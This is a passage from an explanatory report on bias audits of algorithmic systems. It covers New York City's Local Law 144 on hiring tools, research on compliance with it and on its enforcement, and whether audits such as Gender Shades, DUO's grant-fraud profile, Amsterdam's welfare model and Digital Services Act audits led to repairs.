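Another auditor should be able to repeat the calculations and see what they cover, especially since companies may describe a narrow result too broadly. For the original test, the report could include:

| Item | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 4.2, file hash, cut-off score of 70 | Whether the employer still uses this tool |
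| Dates | Applications from January 2025 to June 2026, tested in September 2026 | Whether the results are out of date |
| Data source | Employer's logs, checked against confirmation emails; self-reported sex | Whether records could be missing |
| Exclusions | 38 applicants of unknown sex, of whom the tool recommended 17 | How far they could change the ratio |
| Access | Scores, logs and staff, but no training data | What the auditor could not test |
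| Payment | Fixed fee from the employer; no other work for it or the vendor | Conflicts of interest |
| Plan and counts | Criteria dated before testing; applicants and recommendations for every group | Whether the verdict follows from the rules and numbers |

The report should also record test failures that the employer later fixed. If it contained only the final 0.94, nobody could learn that the old version had disadvantaged women or look for those it wrongly rejected.

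### When to test again

A yearly audit could leave a new fault unnoticed for months. The employer should order new tests earlier if:

- the vendor changes the model or the software that reads CVs, or the employer changes the cut-off score;
- the employer uses the tool for a new kind of job, or starts recruiting somewhere that attracts different applicants;
- several complaints point to the same cause, such as a CV layout;
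- a court or legislature changes what the employer has to justify;
- routine monitoring finds a large gap.

Not every change requires a full audit. After a software update, the employer could run 500 stored CVs through the old and new versions. If more answers differ between the versions than between two runs of the same version, it should repeat the discrimination tests. If the cut-off score changes, the employer should always recalculate the selection rates.

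Monitoring also produces false alarms. If an employer tests each month's new applicants at the 5% significance level, a tool that treats both groups alike has a 46% chance of at least one alarm in a year. Testing at about 0.4% each month would lower that chance to roughly 5%, but it would also miss more real problems. The employer could instead keep the 5% level and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as a failed audit.

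## What New York City's mandatory bias audits showed

New York City was the first government to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers and state auditors have since studied whether employers publish the audits, what the published numbers mean and how well the city checks them. They found faults in the test, the range of tools the law covers and enforcement, and fixing one would not fix the others.

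### What the law requires

Local Law 144 bars employers from using a covered tool that has not had its yearly audit. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, the published summary of the audit must include the rates and impact ratios described earlier, the number of applicants in each group, the number of people whose group is unknown, the source of the data, the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool.

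Employers must notify applicants who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. The notice must state that the employer uses such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 for Black applicants and keep using the tool without breaking the law. The department refers any discrimination claim to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The law also doesn't give every applicant a right to a human reviewer. The notice only has to explain how to request an accommodation that another law guarantees, such as one for a disability.

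Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether a violation is one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. If each tool counts as one violation, using one illegally for a full year would cost at most $547,500.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this definition under the city's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition.

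The law would probably cover the tool in the hypothetical example, because the employer's recruiters seldom open the rejected files. Another employer could screen applicants with the same tool, instruct recruiters to give its output no more weight than work experience, and conclude that it needs no audit.

This wording was contentious before the law took effect. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Vendors and hiring platforms generally thought the law too broad, while civil society groups often wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. The city kept the test. A narrow definition has some merit because it gives employers a reason to rely less on software, but an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

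#### The search for audits and notices

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

| Employers | Number examined | Audit reports | Notices |
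|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that their tool wasn't covered, or might still be looking for an auditor. They might also have an audit that they never posted, or that they posted where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law.

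The researchers also asked employers directly, through emails sent by the consumer group Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits, and one said it used such tools only for jobs outside New York City.

The 5% figure is also a poor estimate for the city as a whole. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. It also included employers whose audits the researchers had found in an earlier search, which would tend to raise the figure. But the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent by email.

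Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on audits under the law. Several complained that the definition left too much to interpretation, and one said it created "huge loopholes". The interviews help explain how employers could avoid an audit, but they can't show how many did.

#### What applicants could do with an audit

The law depends partly on applicants, who are supposed to read the results and decide whether to apply. The students often failed to find an audit report after clicking through an average of 19 pages. Of the documents they thought might be audit reports, only 31% were. The others included privacy notices, diversity reports and financial audits.

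Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 distinct reports they collected explained enough to help an applicant decide. Even a clear report would not show how the tool compares with a human recruiter. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 for the tool might prefer a recruiter, but no law requires the employer to publish the recruiter's ratio, which could be worse.

### What the published ratios measured

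Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job as one audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined.

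Wright and colleagues reported a much more favourable result: only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The results differ partly because they counted individual ratios, while the 53% is the share of audits with at least one low ratio. If an audit contains 20 independent ratios and each has a 2% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 33% chance that at least one will be. The 53% therefore doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. Some low ratios may also reflect chance in small groups.

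#### Missing applicants

In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several, these unclassified applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues used bounds like those derived earlier to calculate how low each ratio could be. If all the unclassified applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If they were spread across groups in the same proportions as the classified applicants, 28% could be below 0.8.

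Suppose a tool recommended 50 of 100 applicants known to be Asian, and the group selected most often had a rate of 55%. The published ratio is 0.91. Another 400 applicants are unclassified. If all 400 were Asian and the tool rejected them, the ratio would be 0.18. If Asian applicants make up a tenth of the classified applicants, then under the milder assumption 40 of the 400 are Asian, and the lowest possible ratio is 0.65.

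Both percentages describe the worst case, and the first assumption can't be true of every group at once, so neither is an estimate of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. But they show that a published ratio above 0.8 is often weak evidence that the true ratio is too.

#### Invented data

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the auditor had used in another 9%. The city allows test data when there are too few real records, and requires only that the summary explain why the auditor used it and where it came from.

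Some auditors filled the gap with randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants. With enough applicants, about half of every group will score above the median, so every ratio will be close to 1 no matter how the real tool behaves. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

#### Pooled employers

An auditor can combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer may rely on the resulting audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. The rules do not set a minimum contribution, so an employer could contribute records for 50 applicants to a pool of 50,000 and publish ratios that barely reflect its own hiring.

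Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that different employers had posted. They thought that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by the vendor HireVue probably shared some analyses. Sharing analyses may be legal, but a reader usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Pooling data can also hide adverse impact in individual jobs, as the pymetrics study showed. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job.

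The data in an audit may not represent New York. Eticas, an audit firm that sells software for complying with the law, reports in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the demographic mix in some published audits suggested the data came from outside the city. The rules don't limit the period or region the data can cover, although an auditor who restricts the data should explain why.

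#### Reports that disappeared

Some employers and auditors posted a new annual audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues began saving permanent copies, but had to drop one report that disappeared before they saved it. They found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers might have skipped the yearly audit, stopped using the tool or moved the report.

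Even when reports from both 2023 and 2024 were still available, they were difficult to compare. Without a version number for the tool, a reader can't tell whether a ratio improved because the tool was fixed or because the applicants were different. Some of the 2024 reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

#### How auditors got their data

In interviews with Groves and colleagues, auditors described problems that a published table would not show. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but vendors often hold the data, and several auditors had trouble getting it from them. One auditor pointed out that the guidance barely covered sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave excellent results. The auditors said they would not do this themselves.

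The city forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some auditors still guessed both from names. One interviewee described a client that had no data on sex and assumed half its applicants were women because about half the US population is female. That assumption doesn't identify which applicants are women, so it can't be used to calculate their actual selection rate.

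Some employers had their own staff do early audits, on the theory that another department within the company counted as independent. The city's guidance rules this out. Because the interviews were anonymous and some auditors declined to take part, the interviews are good evidence that these practices occurred but not of how common they were.

#### Audits that nobody published

Published results may look better than unpublished ones. Several auditors told Wright and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in the city.

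An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad audit result. Publishing it could give applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fine. Outside studies can't measure how much this skews the published results, because researchers would need to see the unpublished reports.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, DLA Piper reports. The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had violated the law.

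DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law, reported that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Some may involve the same company, and nobody had established that each one was a violation. The comparison is still strong evidence that the city's reviews missed problems, because both teams examined the same companies.

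It is much weaker evidence about compliance in general, because the department took the 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits. An employer that ignored the law altogether would not have been on those lists.

#### Complaints and test calls

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received only two about hiring tools in two years, according to the business blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. DCI Consulting also describes the number of complaints as extremely low but doesn't give a figure.

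The state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, to find out whether complaints reached the department. According to the blog post, they made 12 calls and operators routed three correctly, which matches the 75% failure rate that DLA Piper reports. The sample is small, but the 95% Wilson interval for correct routing runs from 9% to 53%, so operators were probably mishandling close to half of such calls or more. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

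The low number of complaints is therefore not evidence that violations are rare. The department's guidance also asks people to name the tool in their complaint, but an applicant who never received a notice may not know that the employer used one.

#### The city's reply

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to DCI Consulting. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and staff training. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers repeated their audits each year, and have its investigators use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

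It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors had found, though it might review some. Its claim that violations are not widespread is hard to accept because its own reviews had missed most of the potential problems and most test calls had been misrouted.

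Wright and colleagues had assumed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that it had that power but rarely used it. If the auditors are right, the city could fix much of the enforcement failure without new legislation.

### Repairs for each failure

The researchers proposed changes that address different parts of the problem:

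| Failure | How it could affect the invented employer | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Test | It publishes a pooled ratio of 0.9 while the ratio for its sales jobs is 0.6 | Test at the cut-offs employers use, explain how the auditor combined the data, and publish bounds for missing data |
| Scope | It declares that recruiters give the tool little weight and skips the audit | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result |
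| Enforcement | It publishes no audit, and nobody notices | Require employers to register an audit before using a tool, and keep all reports in one public collection |

Eticas suggests that regulators also re-examine a small random sample of audited tools in depth, running each system to check the data the company supplied. This would help detect cherry-picked records, which a better formula or a public collection would not reveal.

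Wright and colleagues also suggest adding a minimum impact ratio to the law, which has no pass mark. A minimum would make the audits matter more, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to choose favourable data or declare their tools exempt. It would work best if the city closed those loopholes first.

### Changes in 2026

The department now has more capacity to investigate. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner after the Comptroller's report. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, with algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that in October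 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. These could provide information missing from the published audits, but requiring them does not change what an auditor has to measure.

With more investigators, the city could find employers that skipped an audit and question those that claim an exemption. But under Local Law 144 alone, it still couldn't penalise an employer for an impact ratio of 0.3. It might also have to accept an audit based on random numbers if the employer had too few real records and the summary disclosed where the numbers came from.

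## Whether audits change systems

An employer can comply with Local Law 144 without changing its tool, so New York's audits reveal little about whether auditing makes systems better. Audits elsewhere provide more evidence, but people who say that an audit "worked" can mean four different things:

| Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The audit found a real problem | A second test, or records from someone else, confirm the finding |
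| The owner fixed it | The new version does better on the same test, preferably with fresh cases |
| The people affected are better off | Fewer of them lose interviews, money or privacy, or they get redress |
| Other organisations changed too | Measurements of unaudited organisations before and after the audit |

Each of these can happen without the next. For example, the hypothetical employer's vendor could stop its tool from penalising career breaks, while recruiters kept rejecting the women it now recommended.

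### Face analysis

Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru's study of software that classifies faces by gender, is the audit with the best-known follow-up. In May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of members of parliament. They sent the companies the results on 19 December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two took about 190 days.

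Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named. The table gives the gap in error rates between the groups each product classified worst and best:

| Company | Named in 2018? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
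| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

This is strong evidence that the problem was real and that the named companies reduced it. Error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women and barely changed for lighter-skinned men, whose rates were already very low. The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, so the companies could not simply have trained on them, although the first paper described the set in enough detail for someone to rebuild it.

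The comparison is weaker evidence that naming the companies caused the repairs. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so those products might have started out worse and improved just as fast as the named companies' products.

The retest also shows why someone other than the system's owner should repeat the measurement. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

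There is little evidence that Gender Shades left people with darker skin better off. It tested how well systems guess someone's gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that false matches could be 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM also built a more varied dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to this use. In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. Campaigners had been citing Gender Shades for two years by then, but the companies acted during nationwide protests against racism, so the audit was at most one cause.

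### Twitter's image cropping

In September 2020, Twitter users posted pictures with a white face and a Black face far apart, and found that the site's automatic preview often showed only the white one. Twitter had used a model to crop previews since 2018 and said its earlier tests had found no bias.

Twitter's researchers Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra then ran a larger test, joining pairs of portraits and recording which face the cropping model kept. In May 2021 they reported that the model departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people over Black people and by 8% in favour of women over men. That month Twitter began to show ordinary photographs uncropped in its mobile apps.

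The users' examples had exaggerated the racial gap, but the larger test confirmed that one existed. Twitter's repair also reached users directly, because showing whole pictures removed the model's decision instead of adjusting its score. The repair was unusually easy to make. An employer with 50,000 applicants can't simply drop its screening model and have recruiters read every application.

### Dutch student grants

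The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile to help choose whom to check for false claims. The profile gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based these factors on "experience and common sense", without objective justification.

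Lawyers raised possible ethnic profiling with DUO in court cases in 2021 and 2022, and a student filed a discrimination complaint, according to Dutch News' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023). DUO kept using the profile. In June 2023, journalists published the experience of 32 lawyers who had represented accused students. Of the lawyers' 376 cases, 97% involved students from ethnic minorities, according to Dutch News' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. The education minister then stopped the algorithm and ordered an investigation, Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024) reports.

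Most of the formal audits came after that decision, so they did not cause it, but they measured the problem and supported the case for redress. The foundation Algorithm Audit used national statistics on students' origins, and Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) summarises the results. The profile labelled students with a non-European background "high risk" twice as often as students of Dutch descent, and investigators chose to visit them 6.2 times as often. Even among students the profile labelled low risk, those with a non-European background were 1.8 times as likely to get a visit. Repairing the profile alone would therefore have left much of the disparity in place.

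#### Finding the group without demographic data

Most auditors can't get such statistics. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether an auditor could have found the affected group without them. Their software repeatedly splits students into clusters to isolate those whom the profile flags unusually often. It uses 80% of the records to form the clusters and the rest to check that the differences are not chance. For 214,599 students in 2014, it produced three clusters:

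| Main characteristics | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

The software was bound to find some difference, because it sorted students by the same three characteristics that determined their scores. It is useful for suggesting whom to investigate next, but an auditor would still need outside knowledge to recognise that the third cluster contained many students with a migration background.

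#### Redress

The government apologised in 2024 and decided to repay the fines and reclaimed grants of about 10,000 students. In 2026 it added compensation. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that these students can receive €2,000 each, while another 12,000 who had a home visit without financial consequences can receive €500. Students with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment.

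This is the clearest case here in which affected people received money, but the process has been slow and expensive. Some students will have waited more than a decade, and it may last until 2030. The budget is €80 million, half of it for running the scheme. The standard payments would total about €26 million if everyone accepted them.

There is less evidence that other agencies changed. Holstege and colleagues quote the chair of the data protection authority, who warned that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in Dutch government agencies. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) called for strict regulation of such profiling.

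### Amsterdam's live test

Amsterdam looked for bias before its welfare-fraud model affected anyone. The model used 15 facts about each applicant to decide whose application deserved investigation, and the city hoped it would lead to fewer investigations and find more errors in each hundred. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* traces what happened. The city's main measure was the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged:

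| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First model, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones |
| After the repair | Almost no gap between Western and non-Western nationalities |
| Live pilot, June to August 2023 | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men |

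To repair the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to cases of people with Western nationalities, and less to those of people with non-Western ones, among applications that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among the others. This closed the gap the city had targeted but widened one between full-time parents and other applicants.

If the city had stopped testing at that point, it could have reported a successful repair. In the pilot, investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding a real problem hardly changed. One likely reason for the extra investigations is that the cut-off score was too low. Over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. The low cut-off does not explain why the bias reversed. The city shelved the model in November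 2023.

Ending the pilot spared applicants unnecessary investigations but did not give them an unbiased process, because caseworkers using the old procedure had wrongly investigated women more often than men. Lighthouse Reports depended on the city to run its tests because privacy law prevented it from seeing individual records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results.

Some critics had opposed any such model. One of them, de Zwart, argued that no technical adjustment could remove the risk to recipients' rights, according to a feature republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The pilot does not settle that argument, but it shows that a fix that works in testing can still fail in use.

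### Public audit offices

Public audit offices can return years later to check what an agency did in response to an audit. The New York State Comptroller did this and found that New York City had only partly followed the Comptroller's 2023 audit. In 2022, the Dutch Court of Audit found that six of the nine government algorithms it examined failed to meet basic requirements. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) describes the framework the court used. Neither office measured whether people got better decisions afterwards.

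In 2020 the UK's National Audit Office found that the online system for advance welfare payments was vulnerable to fraud, with a suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) responded with new controls, including a machine-learning model, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* notes that the audit office later turned to the risks of the model itself. The department has since published a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but there is no evidence that the audit office caused this. IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, then relied on that assessment, the audit office's report and other official documents to conclude that the safeguards were effective. Because the fairness assessment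 is the department's judgment of its own system, these sources do not amount to several independent tests of the model.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act provides a larger set of repeated audits. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo and pay for an independent audit each year, according to Google's report on the measures it took after its audit (Google, 2025). The audits cover recommendation algorithms, advertising, content removal and other duties. If the result is not positive, the company must take measures to implement the auditor's recommendations (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the services under these rules (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

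KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the first round of audits, covering 19 services, with the second, covering 23. The share of negative opinions fell overall but rose for some duties:

| Duty | Negative, 2024 | Negative, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All duties | 11% | 6% |
| Explaining recommendations and offering a version without profiling | 13–25% | 0% |
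| Avoiding manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Giving reasons for restricting a user's content | 26% | 5% |
| Telling people promptly what happened to content they reported | 15% | 43% |
| Giving priority to reports from officially recognised experts | 0% | 23% |

The share of services with a negative overall opinion hardly changed, from 84% in the first year to 83% in the second. KPMG also found limited evidence that short-term corrections to content moderation would last. KPMG audits some of these services, so it has an interest in showing that the audits help. Four services were new in the second year, which makes the averages harder to compare.

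The fall from 11% to 6% may also include problems that nobody fixed. These percentages exclude cases in which auditors gave no opinion, so a negative opinion that becomes no opinion looks like progress. This happened at X. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced risks to society. X declined to implement the recommendations, partly because the Commission was already investigating the same duties. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which withheld its opinion on duties under investigation.

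Albert found that most first-round auditors checked procedures and paperwork when examining these risks. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticises the auditors' reluctance to interpret the law. EPD's *The Digital Services Act* compared the companies' own risk reports from the first two rounds and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

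In the third round of reports, which companies began publishing in late 2026, one company left a problem unfixed after an audit had found it. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Most companies did start comparing their child protection with the Commission's 2025 guidelines, but Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not establish whether users are safe.

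Some of the clearest changes followed action by the European Commission. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes how TikTok promised a better public archive of advertisements after a Commission investigation, and how the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over X's archive. Audits may have contributed evidence, but nobody has shown how much.

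### Would the changes have happened anyway?

Famous audits are a biased sample, because people remember and study the ones that led to something. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out that internal auditors' results rarely reach outsiders, so nobody can count how many companies ignored them. Audits that find little also attract less attention. The campaign group Foxglove concluded that, as far as it could tell, a DWP fraud algorithm did not cause unfair targeting of disabled people. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers received a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. This useful result seldom appears in lists of successful audits.

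Companies also change their products for commercial reasons, and governments respond to lawsuits and elections. Defenders of audits can reply that publicity and outside pressure are part of how an audit works, so it makes no sense to subtract the effect of newspaper articles from the effect of the audit. Gender Shades planned for this pressure by giving the companies time to respond, naming several competitors at once and seeking press coverage, so that a company would look bad if its rivals improved first.

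The reply is convincing for Gender Shades and helps explain why DUO ignored lawyers but a minister responded to journalists. It does not apply to routine audits. Newspapers will not keep covering hiring tools with an impact ratio of 0.78, and a confidential report creates no public pressure.

### Conditions in which change followed

| Case | Published findings | Named owner | Regulator or court | Repeat test | What followed |
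|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Yes | Three companies | No | By outside researchers | Smaller error gaps |
| Twitter | Yes | Twitter | No | By the company, after users' tests | Photos shown uncropped |
| DUO | Yes | Agency and minister | Both | With national statistics | Profile stopped, refunds |
| Amsterdam | Yes | City | No decisive role | Live pilot | Model shelved |
| X's risk duties | Yes | X | Commission investigating | New auditor gave no opinion | No repair shown |

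Every case in the table, including the last, had a published audit and a named owner, so these two conditions are not enough to secure a repair. They may still be necessary, but the table has no secret or anonymous audits to compare. A regulator was not essential at Microsoft or Twitter, where the repair was cheap and fitted the company's interests. Pressure from a regulator or court probably matters more when a repair would be expensive or drive users away, as age checks would at Pornhub. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, suggests that regulators should ensure that action follows when an audit finds harm.

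A repeat test may not lead anyone to repair a system, but it can show whether a repair worked. Without one, Amsterdam would have wrongly believed that its repair had worked.

### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could learn more if a regulator introduced audits in stages. Suppose a state decides to audit every vendor of hiring tools but has enough auditors for only half in the first year. It draws the first half at random. A separate team measures all the tools before the first audits and again a year later, using the same method and new applications. The effect is:

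> effect = change among audited vendors − change among vendors still waiting

Suppose the gap in false negative rates between women and men falls from 12 points to 6 among audited vendors and from 12 to 9 among vendors still waiting for an audit. The audits then account for 3 of the audited vendors' 6 points of improvement. Gender Shades could have supported this calculation if someone had also tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017.

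The draw should be among vendors rather than employers, because a vendor that repairs its tool for one customer may repair it for all. This limits the sample size. If the change in the gap typically varies by 8 points from vendor to vendor, a study with 20 vendors in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 7 points. Detecting a 3-point effect as reliably would take about 110 vendors in each half. Repeated measurements could reduce the number of vendors needed.

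The researchers should also record which applicants get interviews and jobs, because a tool's score can improve without improving those outcomes. They should count withdrawn tools separately, because the average gap shrinks when the worst vendors leave the market, even if no tool has been fixed. To isolate the effect of publicity, the state could publish half of the first year's reports immediately and the rest a year later.

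Vendors awaiting an audit may improve their tools in anticipation, which would make the measured effect too small. Comparing them with vendors in a state that plans no audits would help detect this and show whether change spreads beyond the audited companies. The hardest problem is ethical, because the measuring team may find serious discrimination at a vendor whose audit is a year away. The plan should specify how severe discrimination must be for the team to report it at once, and the analysis should keep that vendor in its original group.
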